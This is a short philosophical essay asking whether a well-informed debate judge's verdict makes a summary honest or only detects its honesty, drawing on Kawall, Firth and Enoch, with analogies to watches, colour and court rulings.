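Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, calls Firth's version the best-known defence of an ideal observer theory. Kawall explains that in these theories the observer's attitudes make an action right, rather than merely identifying an action that was already right. Similarly, in debate, a well-informed judge's verdict might make an answer correct or only detect that it is correct.

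A judge's verdict can only detect whether a number is prime, because 91 isn't prime even if every judge thinks it is. If verdicts can also only detect honesty, then debate may be a good test of honesty, but something else defines it.

Suppose instead that the verdict makes the summary honest. David Enoch's 2005 paper "Why Idealize?" raises a problem for views of this kind. We prefer an accurate watch to a bad one because there is an independent fact about the time, which the bad watch would get wrong. Similarly, if there is an independent fact about honesty, we have an obvious reason to want a judge who is informed, unbiased and unhurried. If the verdict creates the fact, a hasty judge has nothing to get wrong, and we need some other reason to prefer a careful one.

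One reply compares honesty to colour. Perhaps being red consists in looking red to normal viewers in normal light. Specifying normal light isn't arbitrary, because we already don't call a white wall red when a red lamp shines on it. Similarly, we stop calling a summary honest when we learn that it left out something important. This justifies giving the judge all the relevant facts and enough time to understand them, but it doesn't tell us whether to choose a journalist or a lawyer as the judge when both know the facts and still disagree.

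Another worry is that people can't know how an ideal judge would decide. Kawall argues that many other moral theories face similar difficulties and that we often do know how ideal observers would react. For example, we can be confident without holding a debate that no informed and careful judge would call a summary honest if it contained made-up trial results.

This kind of confidence isn't possible in borderline cases, but a verdict might still settle them as a court ruling does. If a law bans vehicles from a park, a court can rule that a skateboard counts as a vehicle, and the ruling is legally binding even if the meaning of "vehicle" didn't require it. It is binding because people accept the court's authority. A debate judge has no such authority over the word "honest" unless the people who use the definition agree to accept the judge's verdict.
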